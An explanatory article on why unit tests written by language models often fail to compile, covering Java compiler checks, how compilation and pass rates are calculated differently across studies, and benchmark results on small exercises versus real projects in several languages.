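# Compilation failures in unit tests written by language models, from small programs to real projects

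## What a unit test is and what a compiler checks in it

A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code, usually a single function or method, and checks the result. Developers run unit tests automatically, often after every change, to catch mistakes early and to detect changes that break working code. Writing the tests by hand is slow, and many projects have none. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites surveys in which writing tests can take more than 15% of development time. *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests* (Siddiq, Santos and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 82,447 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, of which only 17% contained test files.

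Large language models can write unit tests in seconds, but a test is of no use until it runs. In a language such as Java, a test must compile before it can run. The compiler first checks the code against the rules of the language, then translates it into a form that the machine can execute. Many generated tests fail this check, and they fail more often in real projects than in small exercises.

### The parts of a unit test

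The Java method below uses a loop to compute the greatest common divisor of two integers. Siddiq and colleagues show a recursive sample for the same task from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems.

```java
package numbers;

class GreatestCommonDivisor {
    public static int greatestCommonDivisor(int a, int b) {
        while (b != 0) {
            int rest = a % b;
            a = b;
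            b = rest;
        }
        return a;
    }
}
```

A unit test for it could look like this:

```java
package numbers;

import org.junit.jupiter.api.Test;
import static org.junit.jupiter.api.Assertions.assertEquals;

class GreatestCommonDivisorTest {
    @Test
    void findsTheCommonDivisor() {
        int a = 12;
        int b = 18;
        int result = GreatestCommonDivisor.greatestCommonDivisor(a, b);
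        assertEquals(6, result);
    }
}
```

The two import lines bring in JUnit, the usual testing library for Java, and `@Test` marks the methods that JUnit should run as tests. Python has no universal marker like this and relies on names that begin with `test`, as *Chat-like Asserts Prediction with the Support of Large Language Model* (2024) explains.

The method that a test is meant to check is its focal method, here `greatestCommonDivisor`. The three lines that set up the inputs and make the call form the test prefix. The last line is the assertion, which compares the actual result with the expected one. Researchers call the source of the expected value the oracle. Here the expected value is 6, and the oracle is arithmetic. A compiler does not check whether the expected value is correct, so `assertEquals(7, result)` also compiles, and the test fails when it runs.

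The focal method can be harder to identify in longer tests. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) gives the example of a test that creates a savings account, calls `withdraw`, and then calls `getBalance` to see what is left. The focal method is `withdraw` because it is the last call that changes the account, while `getBalance` only inspects it. Researchers who use a program to sort thousands of tests need a mechanical rule. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020) takes the last call before the assertion as the focal method, or the call inside the assertion's parentheses if there is one. If the savings-account test called `getBalance` inside the assertion, this rule would wrongly pick `getBalance`.

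### What must succeed before the test can run

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) models a compiler as a function that takes text and returns a yes-or-no verdict and an error message, which is empty when the verdict is yes. Compilers also do other work, such as optimizing the code, but programmers commonly use "compiling" to mean only the checking. The test above gets a "yes" only if it passes a series of checks, which real compilers partly interleave.

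The compiler parses a test by breaking its text into statements and blocks, which requires nothing beyond the file itself. Parsing fails if a brace is missing or if a sentence of English appears above the code. Siddiq and colleagues found model output with explanations around the code and classes cut off at the model's length limit. Most compilation failures, however, come from typing errors, according to earlier work that *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) cites.

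**Packages and imports.** Java groups classes into packages, and a file must import a class from another package before it can use the class's short name. Oracle's *Chapter 7. Packages and Modules*, part of the official Java specification, makes it an error to import an inaccessible class and requires a static import to name a static member that exists. An import applies only to the file that contains it, so a test must repeat any of the tested class's imports that it needs.

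**Names.** Each remaining name must match a declaration, and one that doesn't is called an unresolved symbol. Oracle's *Chapter 6. Names* gives an example of a program that does not compile because it calls `p.nPoints()` as a method, when `nPoints` is a variable in the class `Point`. In the same way, writing `GreatestCommonDivisor.gcd(a, b)` would stop the test above from compiling, although a human reader would know what it meant.

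A Java class may have several methods with the same name, or several constructors, if their parameters differ. The compiler chooses among them in up to three rounds, which Oracle specifies. It first looks for candidates that accept the arguments without converting plain values such as `int` into objects or back. If it finds none, it allows that conversion. If it still finds none, it also considers candidates that take a variable number of arguments. When several fit in the same round, the compiler picks the most specific one, or reports an error if the rules don't identify one. For example, JUnit's `assertEquals` has versions for `int`, `long`, `double`, general objects and other types. Two `int` values fit the `int`, `long` and `double` versions because Java widens integers automatically, and the compiler picks the `int` version because it is the most specific.

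The compiler chooses constructors, which create new objects, in the same way. When none fits, the standard Java compiler lists each candidate and the reason for rejecting it. In OpenJDK bug report *JDK 8333822*, the compiler reports "no suitable constructor found" and rejects two candidates, one because it takes a different number of arguments and the other because it takes an argument of a different type.

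**Types and access rights.** The type of a call's return value must fit where the test uses it, so `String result = ...` would fail here. The test must also have access to the code it names. `GreatestCommonDivisor` is not declared `public`, so only code in the package `numbers` can use it, even though the method inside it is public. A test in another package could not use the class, even with an import. This matters because the models that Siddiq and colleagues studied sometimes changed or dropped the package line. The researchers wrote a small program to restore it.

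**Dependencies.** The compiler must be able to find every class a test uses. In Java, it searches the class path, a list of locations that a build tool such as Maven normally assembles from the project's settings. An import that works in one project can fail in another. For example, the `@Test` annotation is in `org.junit.jupiter.api` in JUnit 5 but in `org.junit` in JUnit 4, so a correct JUnit 5 test does not compile in a project that has only JUnit 4. The project's own code must also compile. Siddiq and colleagues selected 53 open-source projects but discarded six because they could not compile the source.

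A single error normally keeps the whole file from compiling. If a model writes ten tests in one class, as Siddiq and colleagues asked theirs to do, a wrong name in one test keeps the other nine from running.

### From two integers to a service class

A few lines of source code show everything the divisor test has to get right: the package, the class name, the method name, the two integer parameters and the integer return type. The method is static, like all the methods under test in the Java version of HumanEval, so the test can call it without creating an object.

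Code in business applications tends to look different. Suppose that a class `InvoiceService` adds tax to an invoice, and that its constructor needs three objects from the same project: a store of customers, a table of tax rates and a log. The test still has a prefix, a call and an assertion:

```java
@Test
void addsTheRegionalTax() throws UnknownCustomerException {
    CustomerStore customers = new InMemoryCustomerStore();
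    customers.add(new Customer("C7", Region.NORTH));
    TaxTable taxes = TaxTable.of(Region.NORTH, 20);
    AuditLog log = new AuditLog(new LogSettings());

    InvoiceService service = new InvoiceService(customers, taxes, log);
    Money total = service.totalWithTax("C7", Money.euros(100));

    assertEquals(Money.euros(120), total);
}
```

To write this, a model must get the following additional facts right:

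- Ten project types exist under exactly these names, and the test imports every one that belongs to another package.
- `CustomerStore` is an interface, a list of methods without code behind them, so `new CustomerStore()` is an error. The test needs a class that implements it.
- The method `add` belongs to `CustomerStore` itself. Java searches the declared type of the variable, so an `add` that only `InMemoryCustomerStore` had would not count.
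- A `Customer` takes a text and a `Region`, and `Region` has a value called `NORTH`.
- `TaxTable` has a private constructor, and other code obtains a table through `TaxTable.of`.
- `AuditLog` needs a `LogSettings` object, which has a constructor of its own.
- `InvoiceService` takes its three objects in this order.
- `totalWithTax` expects an amount of type `Money`, where a plain number would not do, and it returns `Money`.
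- It can also throw `UnknownCustomerException`, which Java obliges the test to catch or declare.

The difficulty is in the prefix and doesn't depend on how hard the tax calculation is. `totalWithTax` may be a single multiplication, simpler than the divisor method. *Seed&Steer* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same obstacles in real Java code: nested objects, preconditions, and calls that must come in a certain order.

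The compiler does not catch every mistake of this sort. If the test leaves out the line that adds the customer, it still compiles but throws an exception when it runs. `assertEquals(120, total)` also compiles, even though no version of the method is written for a number and a `Money`. In its second round, the compiler can convert 120 to an object, and one version of the method accepts any two objects. The assertion then fails when the test runs, because a number is not equal to an amount of money.

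Programmers often use mocks instead of building the real objects. A mock is a stand-in that returns the values the test specifies. Chu and colleagues contrast a test of `max(a,b)`, which needs only numbers, with a test of a function that makes a network call, which can need a mock of the session. With a mock of `CustomerStore`, the model would not have to find a class that implements it, but it would have to know which mocking library the project includes and which methods of the store `totalWithTax` calls.

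### Compiled and dynamic languages

A wrong method name stops compilation in Java, Rust, Go and C++ because these languages fix the type of each variable before the program runs. Since `service` is an `InvoiceService`, the compiler can reject a call to any method that class doesn't have. In Python and Ruby, a variable can hold any kind of object, and an object can gain methods while the program is running, so the interpreter looks up a method name only when it reaches the line. If the name is wrong, Python raises an `AttributeError` and Ruby raises a `NoMethodError`.

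If a file of ten tests contains one wrong method name, none of the tests run in Java. In Python, the other nine run and only the faulty test fails, or the error goes unnoticed if it is in a branch that the test never enters. Python does reject a file with a syntax error, and a failed import at the top of a test file stops all the tests in it. Separate type checkers can find many wrong names before the code runs, but Python does not require them.

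The compiled languages also differ in strictness. Go rejects a file with an unused import. Rust checks how long each part of a program may refer to a piece of data, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues show a model-written function that breaks this rule even though all its names and types are correct. The function takes a reference to a message's header, deletes the header, and then reads the reference again. It compiles if it copies the header before deleting it.

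Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did better in Python and JavaScript than in strictly typed languages. They attribute the gap partly to smaller amounts of training data and partly to type checks, which can keep code from compiling. Some of Python's apparent advantage may therefore come from its errors appearing later, since a Python test file that loads without error has passed far fewer checks than a Java test file that compiles.

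### EvoSuite and language models as test writers

Automatic test generation is older than language models, and many studies compare the models with EvoSuite, a test generator for Java. Fraser and Arcuri describe how it works in *EvoSuite at the Second Unit Testing Tool Competition*. EvoSuite reads the bytecode, or compiled form, of a Java class and the classes it depends on. A genetic algorithm then varies and recombines whole sets of tests, by default to increase branch coverage, the share of the code's branches that the tests execute. Afterwards EvoSuite shortens the tests, adds assertions, compiles and runs them, and disables any assertion that fails.

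Bytecode records the constructors and methods of each class with their exact types. EvoSuite selects its calls from that record instead of guessing names, so Zhou and colleagues use it as a source of calls that compile. Its assertions are weaker evidence because they record what the code did. If the divisor method wrongly returned 1 for 12 and 18, EvoSuite would record 1 as the expected value and the test would pass. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) note in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* that such assertions detect later changes in behavior but cannot reveal existing faults.

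Complicated objects are hard to build even when a tool has every signature. In the competition, EvoSuite had three minutes to search for tests for each of 63 classes, and its branch coverage averaged 48.63%. It did badly on the JWPL project, where most classes need a valid `Wikipedia` object, which needs a valid `DatabaseConfiguration`. It covered 2% of the branches in that project's `Page` class, though it also ran short of memory there.

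A language model receives a prompt, typically the source code of the focal method and a request for tests, and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software that runs the model draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a special end token.

This procedure doesn't use a compiler or a list of constructors, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) attributes uncompilable output to this gap. How much the gap matters depends on the prompt. Siddiq and colleagues gave their models the full source of the class under test and the JUnit imports, which together cover every name a test of the divisor method needs. For `InvoiceService`, the same prompt would show that the constructor takes a `CustomerStore`, a `TaxTable` and an `AuditLog`, but not how to create them.

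## How compilation and validity rates are measured

To measure how often a model's tests fail, researchers put the tests into a project, compile them, run the ones that compile, and count how many are left after each step. Studies differ in what they count as one test, what total they divide by, and whether they fix or discard tests before counting. The same set of files can have a compilation rate of 90% or zero, depending on these choices.

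### The metrics and the order of the steps

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Compilation rate | tests that compile ÷ tests generated |
| Pass rate | tests that run and succeed ÷ tests generated |
| Line coverage | lines of the focal method that the tests execute ÷ executable lines in the method |
| Mutation score | inserted faults that the tests detect ÷ faults inserted |
| Invocation rate | tests that call the focal method directly ÷ tests generated |

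A test is valid if it compiles, runs and passes on the current code, so the pass rate among all generated tests is also the share of valid tests. A compiled test passes if it finishes without a failed assertion, an uncaught exception or a timeout. Coverage tools record the lines a test executes, even if an assertion later fails.

The last step is mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of the code, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and the tests detect a mutant if they fail on it. The tests must pass on the original code, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) note in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, because a test that always fails gives the same result on a mutant as on the original.

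Take the method `greatestCommonDivisor` and a weak test, which checks only that the result for 12 and 0 is 12. The loop body never runs, so the test executes two of the method's five executable lines, and line coverage is 40%. Now suppose that a tool creates three mutants:

- One returns `b` instead of `a`. The test gets 0 instead of 12 and detects the fault.
- One changes the loop condition from `b != 0` to `b > 0`, which makes no difference for these inputs.
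- One changes `a % b` inside the loop, which the test never reaches.

The mutation score is one in three, or 33%. Zhao and colleagues also report a normalized score, which divides by only the mutants that the tests reach. Here it would be one in two, or 50%. No test could detect a mutant that behaves like the original on every input. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) leaves such mutants out of the total.

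*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby, introduced the invocation rate because some generated tests passed and covered the focal method without calling it directly. In one Go project, a model asked to test `doSort` instead tested `Circle`, a function that calls `doSort`. To catch such cases, a program parses the generated code, lists the names of the functions it calls, and checks whether the focal method is among them.

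This check does not use a compiler, so a test that calls the right method counts as a success even if it does not compile. The check can also give the wrong result in Julia, where several methods may share a name and the argument types decide which one runs. A coding agent wrote a test that called `Base.iterate` on an ordinary queue, and the test passed. The focal method was the version of `iterate` for reversed queues, and the test executed none of its 13 lines.

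Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, give the number of test files at each step of a large experiment. They took 895 complex Java functions, packaged each so that it compiles outside its project, and had four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B) write tests with four prompting methods. One method, a tool called Panta, included a round of repair.

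| Step | Files left | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 14,320 | 100% |
| Compiled | 12,883 | 90.0% |
| Ran without failing | 11,499 | 80.3% |
| Left after removing placeholders and unclassified results | 10,329 | 72.1% |

Someone could quote 90%, 80% or 72% from this experiment as the share of tests that "work".

### Methods, files and projects

The compilation rate can depend on whether it is measured by method or by file. Suppose a model writes ten files with ten test methods each, and one method in every file contains a compilation error. Ninety of the 100 methods have no compilation errors, so the rate by method is 90%. But a single error stops the whole file from compiling, so the rate by file is 0%. If all ten faulty methods were in the same file, the other nine files would compile, and both rates would be 90%.

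To measure the share of methods that compile, researchers must either delete the failing methods and recompile, or compile each method in its own file. The share of files that compile is easier to measure, but it depends on how many tests each file contains. If each method compiles with probability *p*, independently of the others, a file of *n* methods compiles with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.97, a file of ten methods compiles about 74% of the time, and a file of twenty about 54%. Errors are often not independent, because a model that gets a constructor wrong may repeat the mistake in every test that uses it. When errors cluster this way, fewer files fail than the formula predicts.

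A model can lower the share of its test files that compile just by writing more tests, because one error stops the whole file from compiling. This may have happened in an experiment by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024). *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* reports tests written for 778 Java methods by five openly available models from 2023. The models saw no compiler output, and all the tests for each method went into one class. Leaving the other methods of the class under test out of the prompt gave the models more room to answer, and the average number of tests per model rose from 3,654 to 5,434, or from about 4.7 to 7.0 per test class. The share of test classes that compiled fell by 2 to 15 percentage points, while line coverage rose for four of the five models.

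Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the missing information. The longer classes would also have lowered the rate. If 90% of methods were sound, the formula would give 61% for 4.7 tests and 48% for 7.0. The published rates do not separate the two causes.

Measures that treat a whole project or test suite as one unit are stricter. *MultiFileTest* (2025) reports the percentage of projects whose generated tests compile and run as a whole. A single error that prevents this gives the project zero for correctness and coverage, so the researchers also fixed these errors by hand and measured again. Le Quang and colleagues count a suite as passing only if every test in it passes, so a suite with nine correct tests and one wrong assertion fails.

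### Pass rates over all tests and over compiled tests

A pass rate can be calculated as a share of all the tests a model generated or only of those that compiled, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) divides by all generated tests, whereas *TAM-Eval* (2026) divides by the tests that were executed. The counts below are of individual tests and come from Konstantinou and colleagues, who had two models from late 2024 write tests for every class in six Java projects and gave them up to five rounds of error messages.

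| | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,608 | 4,027 |
| Compiled | 3,800 | 2,640 |
| Passed | 2,851 | 2,237 |
| Pass rate over generated tests | 61.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate over compiled tests | 75.0% | 84.7% |

DeepSeek V3 produced the larger share of usable tests because more of its tests compiled. Llama's tests were more likely to pass once they had compiled. When the unit is the same throughout, a reader can convert between the two rates:

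pass rate over generated tests = compilation rate × pass rate over compiled tests

Sometimes readers have to work out from the figures which total a study used. Le Quang and colleagues define their pass rate as a share of compiled tests in the main text, but as a share of all suites in the appendix. Their figures match the appendix definition. For Llama 3.3 on Go, they report 2.69%, which is 19 of 706 suites. Only about 75 of those suites compiled, so the main text's definition would have given about 25%.

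The label "Pass@k" can also mislead, because papers use it for two different measures. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* uses it for the share of all generated tests that are correct, with *k* tests for each function. In research on code generation, it usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model writes five tests for each function and exactly one of them is correct, Pass@5 is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

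Researchers face a similar question when they combine coverage or mutation scores from many methods. Suppose a model's tests cover every line of nine ten-line methods and none of a tenth method with 210 lines. The average of the ten coverage rates is 90%, but the pooled rate, which divides the total lines covered by the total lines, is 90 out of 300, or 30%. Zhao and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure for 13 model configurations on Java code. The correlation between branch coverage and mutation score was 0.82 when they averaged over methods and 0.25 when they pooled.

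### Fixes before the count

Many researchers correct the model's output before compiling it. Siddiq and colleagues report compilation rates before and after their automatic fixes. On the Java version of HumanEval, 70% of the tests written by StarCoder, a 2023 model, compiled before the fixes, compared with fewer than half of those by Codex and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The fixes raised StarCoder's rate the least, by only 6.9%, so part of its lead came from avoiding mistakes that a simple program can correct.

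Yang and colleagues report only one rate, which they measured after adding imports for the project's classes and common libraries. A developer who pasted the model's answer into a file would have to add any missing imports by hand.

A rate can be measured on the model's first answer (single-shot) or after the model has seen error messages and tried to repair its tests. Readers can't tell which one a study reports from names such as "plain" or "zero-shot". Konstantinou and colleagues call their baseline "LLM-Plain" and describe it as zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains no examples, but it returns errors to the model up to five times.

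*YATE*, an earlier paper by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and colleagues (2025), uses the same baseline, which includes ordinary repair. With that baseline, 88.64% of the tests that GPT-4o-mini wrote for whole Java classes compiled. With the YATE tool, which adds more elaborate repair, 94.60% compiled. Both rates were measured after repair, so the difference between them shows what YATE adds to ordinary repair, not how often the model's first attempts compile.

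Repair can also raise the pass rate without making a test more correct. If the number in an assertion differs from the one the code returned, YATE replaces it with the returned number. Like EvoSuite's assertions, the new assertion passes even if the code is wrong.

### Discarded tests

Some tools delete tests that do not compile, which suits developers. Meta's TestGen-LLM, for example, keeps only tests that build, run reliably and add coverage. But the compilation rate measured on such a tool's output will be 100%, however many non-compiling tests the model wrote. Konstantinou and colleagues ran four published tools through software that removes non-compiling tests by design, so they could count the failures directly only for their own baseline.

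A tool can also hide a failure by writing a placeholder where a test is missing. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, 1,073 of Panta's 3,580 files (30%) were placeholders containing only `assertTrue(true)`, which compiles and passes without testing anything. None of Panta's files appears among the compilation failures, so it would look like the best of the four methods on compilation rate alone.

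Coverage computed only on the tests that compile is also misleading, because it leaves out the methods whose tests failed to compile. Suppose a model writes tests for ten methods. The tests for six of them do not compile, and the rest cover 90% of the lines in each of the other four. Average coverage is 90% over those four methods but 36% over all ten. The four are probably also easier to test. Le Quang and colleagues count coverage as zero when a suite does not compile, so their coverage figures include the failures.

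When a class did not compile, Yang and colleagues instead deleted the test methods named in the error messages and tried again, until the class compiled or had no tests left. They report that 52.96% of GPT-4's classes compiled before any deletions and that its tests covered 40.43% of lines. The coverage figure includes classes that compiled only after some of their tests were deleted.

The effect is even larger for the detection of real defects. The same researchers used 413 known defects, but because of compilation failures, GPT-4 produced valid tests for only 65 of them. Those tests detected 39 defects, which is 60% of the 65 and 9% of the 413.

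Scoring only the suites that pass can rank models misleadingly when few suites pass. Le Quang and colleagues calculate one mutation score over all suites and another over only the passing ones. On Go, only three of the 706 suites written by the small model Qwen3 8B passed. Qwen3 8B scores 92% on its passing suites, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 77%, but over all suites it scores 0.4% against 19.6% for GPT-5.2.

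### What "compilation success" means for Ruby, PHP and Julia

The appendix to *XREPOTEST* contains formulas for pass rate, invocation rate, coverage and mutation score, but none for compilation success. It does describe how Le Quang and colleagues sorted failures. They treated compilation in Rust and Go as including checks on types and on whether called functions exist, but in Julia, PHP and Ruby as covering only syntax.

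The following Ruby test misspells both the class and the method:

```ruby
RSpec.describe "InvoiceService" do
  it "adds the regional tax" do
    service = InvoiceServce.new
    expect(service.total_wth_tax("C7", 100)).to eq(120)
  end
end
```

The syntax is correct, so the Python test counts as compiled, even though it fails with a `NameError` when it runs. A Go test with the same mistakes would count as a compilation failure.

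Given only the focal method and the class signature, and no compiler output, Llama 3.3 reached a compilation rate of 98% on Ruby and 11% on Go. Yet fewer than 1% of its Ruby suites passed. The compilation rates for Ruby and Go measure different things, and an average over all five languages mixes them.

Papers define "compilation success rate" differently. *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation* (2025) uses it for the share of test cases that run without an exception, which is closer to a pass rate.

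### Questions to ask of a published rate

- Which model produced the tests, when, in which language, and for what kind of code?
- Is the unit a test method, a file or a whole project, and how many tests does each unit hold?
- Does "compiles" include a check of names and types, or only of syntax?
- Did a person or a program correct the output before the first count?
- How many times did the model see compiler or test output?
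- Is the total everything the model generated, only the tests that compiled, or only what a tool chose to return?
- Do methods without a compiling test count as zero in the coverage and mutation scores, or are they missing from the average?
- Did the researchers look for placeholders, and for expected values copied from the code's own output?

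## Compilation rates in small benchmark programs and in real projects

When a model gets only one attempt, a smaller share of its tests compile in real projects than in small exercises. The size of the drop is less clear, as is how much of it comes from the projects themselves. Comparisons often vary more than the code, such as the length of the test files or the maximum length of the model's answer. A model may also have seen some of the code during training.

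### Older models on HumanEval and SF110

Siddiq and colleagues had three models write tests for two sets of Java code. HumanEval supplied 160 small classes, each with one method to test. The other 194 classes came from 47 projects in SF110, a collection of open-source programs from the hosting site SourceForge. The researchers chose 411 public methods from these 194 classes that return a value and have a written description, excluding methods that only read or set a field.

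The models were Codex, GPT-3.5-Turbo and StarCoder, all from 2023 or earlier. Codex ran twice, once with a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer and once with a limit of 4,000. The models received no compiler output. The table gives the share of test files that compiled before and after a program made simple corrections to their text.

| Model | HumanEval, before fixes | SF110, before fixes | HumanEval, after fixes | SF110, after fixes |
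|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.1% | 9.7% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| StarCoder | 70.0% | 12.7% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Codex (2,000 tokens) | 37.5% | 2.7% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Codex (4,000 tokens) | 44.4% | 3.4% | 99.4% | 83.5% |

Before the fixes, the compilation rate on HumanEval was 4 to 14 times the rate on SF110. Afterwards, the largest gap between the two was about 26 percentage points, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's tests compiled slightly more often on the real projects than on HumanEval.

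The program made seven kinds of corrections. It removed explanations, leftover markers and repeated copies of the prompt, and it restored or corrected the package line. When a file broke off in the middle of a test, the program deleted lines from the bottom and added closing braces until the syntax was correct. It also replaced integers that are too large for Java with a call that converts text to a number. The file then compiles, but the call throws an exception when the test runs because the number is still too large.

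These corrections do not add missing class names, constructors or types, yet they made between 65% and 84% of the failing SF110 files compile, depending on the model. Much of the original gap therefore came from badly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge of the projects.

Siddiq and colleagues write that the fixes raised Codex's compilation rate on SF110 to "over 99%", but their table gives 74.5% and 83.5%. The table is probably right, because a rate above 99% matches Codex's results on HumanEval.

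The SF110 rates also seem to be based on a different total number of files for each model. The researchers list how many files compiled after the fixes, and dividing that number by the compilation rate gives the total.

| Model | SF110 files that compiled | Implied total | Test methods per compiled file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 101 | 2.2 |
| StarCoder | 368 | 527 | 4.5 |
| Codex (2,000 tokens) | 222 | 298 | 6.3 |
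| Codex (4,000 tokens) | 152 | 182 | 6.8 |

With one file per method, every total would be 411. On HumanEval, the same calculation gives the expected 160 for each model. GPT-3.5-Turbo had only 2,096 tokens for a prompt that included the whole class, so long classes would not have fit. That may explain its small total, and its 85.9% may come mainly from short classes.

The files counted in that 85.9% also contained few usable tests. Siddiq and colleagues asked for ten tests per file, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's compiled files averaged 8.6 for HumanEval and 2.2 for SF110. Only 16.1% of its compiled SF110 files had at least one test that passed. About 22% contained an assertion with an unexplained fixed value, compared with more than 90% for the other models, so many may have had no real assertion. The correction that deletes lines from the bottom can continue up to the class declaration, leaving an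 empty test class that still compiles.

For the other models too, every test passed in a smaller share of compiled files on SF110 (7% to 52%) than on HumanEval (52% to 81%).

Line coverage fell much further, from 67–88% on HumanEval to less than 2% on SF110. Compilation errors cannot explain most of that drop, since 70–86% of the SF110 files compiled after the fixes. The SF110 projects were hard to test even for EvoSuite, which reads every signature. All of its files compiled, but its coverage still fell from 96.1% to 27.5%.

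### The same prompts on simpler and more complex projects

Using the same model and prompts to compare two sets of applications removes some of these problems. *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* ("Detecting Semantic Conflicts with LLM-Generated Tests"; Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva, 2025) makes this comparison with Code Llama 70B, an open model that Meta released in January 2024.

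The researchers wanted to find semantic conflicts, in which two developers' changes work separately but interfere when combined. Suppose one developer changes a text-cleaning method to reduce repeated spaces to one, and another changes it to remove repeated words. If the combined method reduces the spaces first, removing a word can leave two spaces in a row. A test with the right input would reveal the problem, but only if the test compiles.

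The study's main set contains 79 merges of parallel changes from 29 open-source Java projects, including the web framework Spring Boot. For comparison, the study adds two applications that imitate business software but have a simpler structure: Cargo Tracker, which follows shipments, and DayTrader, which simulates stock trading.

A program cleaned the model's answers, added the imports of the class under test, and saved each test method in a separate file, so one faulty test could not block the others. The model received no compiler output.

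Despite this help, only 5.1% to 12.0% of the test methods compiled on the merges, depending on the settings. In the setting with the highest rate, the model wrote an average of 10,404 tests per run, of which 1,253 compiled.

Barbosa and colleagues then used the same five prompts on both sets. The compilation rate was 229% to 689% higher on the two simpler applications, or about 3.3 to 7.9 times the rate on the merges. For example, a rate of 7% on the merges would correspond to 23% to 55% on the simpler applications.

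This comparison isolates the effect of the code better than the one between HumanEval and SF110, because the model, the prompts and the unit of counting stayed the same. It also shows that compilation rates can differ greatly between applications that are all much larger than a HumanEval exercise.

Barbosa and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the code, but their comparison does not show which kind of complexity matters. Their prompts contained at most the fields, constructors and focal method of one class. The more complex projects may have required more types from other classes, which these prompts did not describe, and may also have used less familiar libraries. The comparison also included only two simple applications, and others could give different rates.

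### Newer models in Rust, Go, Julia, Ruby and PHP

Le Quang and colleagues tested 14 models in August 2026, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their benchmark, XREPOTEST, contains 3,642 functions: 931 in Rust, 706 in Go, 684 in Julia, 675 in Ruby and 646 in PHP. The functions come from 41 public repositories, such as the website generator Hugo and the search tool ripgrep. Each function has at least ten lines and returns a value.

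In the standard setting, a model received only the focal method and its class signature and had one attempt to write a test suite. A program then placed the suite in the original project and ran it with the project's dependencies and testing tools.

On average, 57.4% of the suites compiled, but that figure mixes the full check in Rust and Go with the syntax-only check in Julia, Ruby and PHP. The difference is visible in the rates of four openly available models:

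| Model | Rust | Go | Julia | Ruby | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.9% | 31.0% | 70.9% | 97.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.0% | 10.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 39.6% | 20.1% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.1% | 18.0% | 63.7% | 84.3% | 68.7% |

Averaged over these four models, the rate is about 26% for Rust and Go and about 83% for the other three languages. Only the Rust and Go columns are relevant to how often a compiler rejects generated tests.

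The more capable commercial models did only somewhat better on Rust. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 41.5% and GPT-5.2 reached 38.8%, slightly below Qwen3-Coder-Next. Yi-Coder, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, reached 26.4%.

For Go, the compilation rate must be at least as high as the average coverage, because a suite that does not compile counts as zero coverage and no suite can cover more than 100% of a function. Claude 4.5 Sonnet covered 43.5% of lines in Go and GPT-5.2 covered 41.3%, so at least those percentages of their suites compiled. Both models had higher compilation rates than the four in the table, whose rates were 31% or lower.

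Compilation was the largest obstacle on Rust, but many suites that compiled still failed. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 58.5% of the suites did not compile, 28.7% compiled but did not pass, and 12.8% passed. If all the suites had compiled and had passed at the same rate as those that did compile, the pass rate would have been about 31%.

In PHP, by contrast, 98.8% of the same model's suites met the weaker definition of compilation, but only 26.9% passed. GPT-5.2 had rates of 97.7% and 10.1%.

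Le Quang and colleagues also compare XREPOTEST with McEval, a benchmark of functions that do not depend on a larger project. Models had much higher pass rates and coverage on McEval. This suggests that real repositories are harder, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from compilation, because tests that crash or expect the wrong value also lower the pass rate.

Shi and colleagues measured a 90% compilation rate on Java functions that were complex but packaged separately, which suggests that dependencies matter more than the difficulty of the function. They used different models and a different programming language from Le Quang and colleagues, and one of their four methods included a round of repair, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

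### The code that real-project benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks taken from real projects usually contain only a small part of the code. Siddiq and colleagues began with 30,916 suitable methods in SF110. They excluded projects with more than 31 suitable methods, partly because of the models' token limits, and removed those that did not compile. This left 411 methods, or 1.3%, so the SF110 results do not cover large projects.

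Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Engineering in LLMs for Automated Unit Test Generation*, also limited the size of the code, keeping only Java classes that fit within 4,096 tokens with all five of their prompts. This reduced their SF110 sample from 346 classes to 182. They added 477 classes from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and 31 classes from two newer projects.

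The researchers asked for tests of a whole class at a time and repeated each request 30 times. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote tests for all three sets. GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B wrote them only for the 31 newer classes because of the cost. All four models date from 2022 or 2023.

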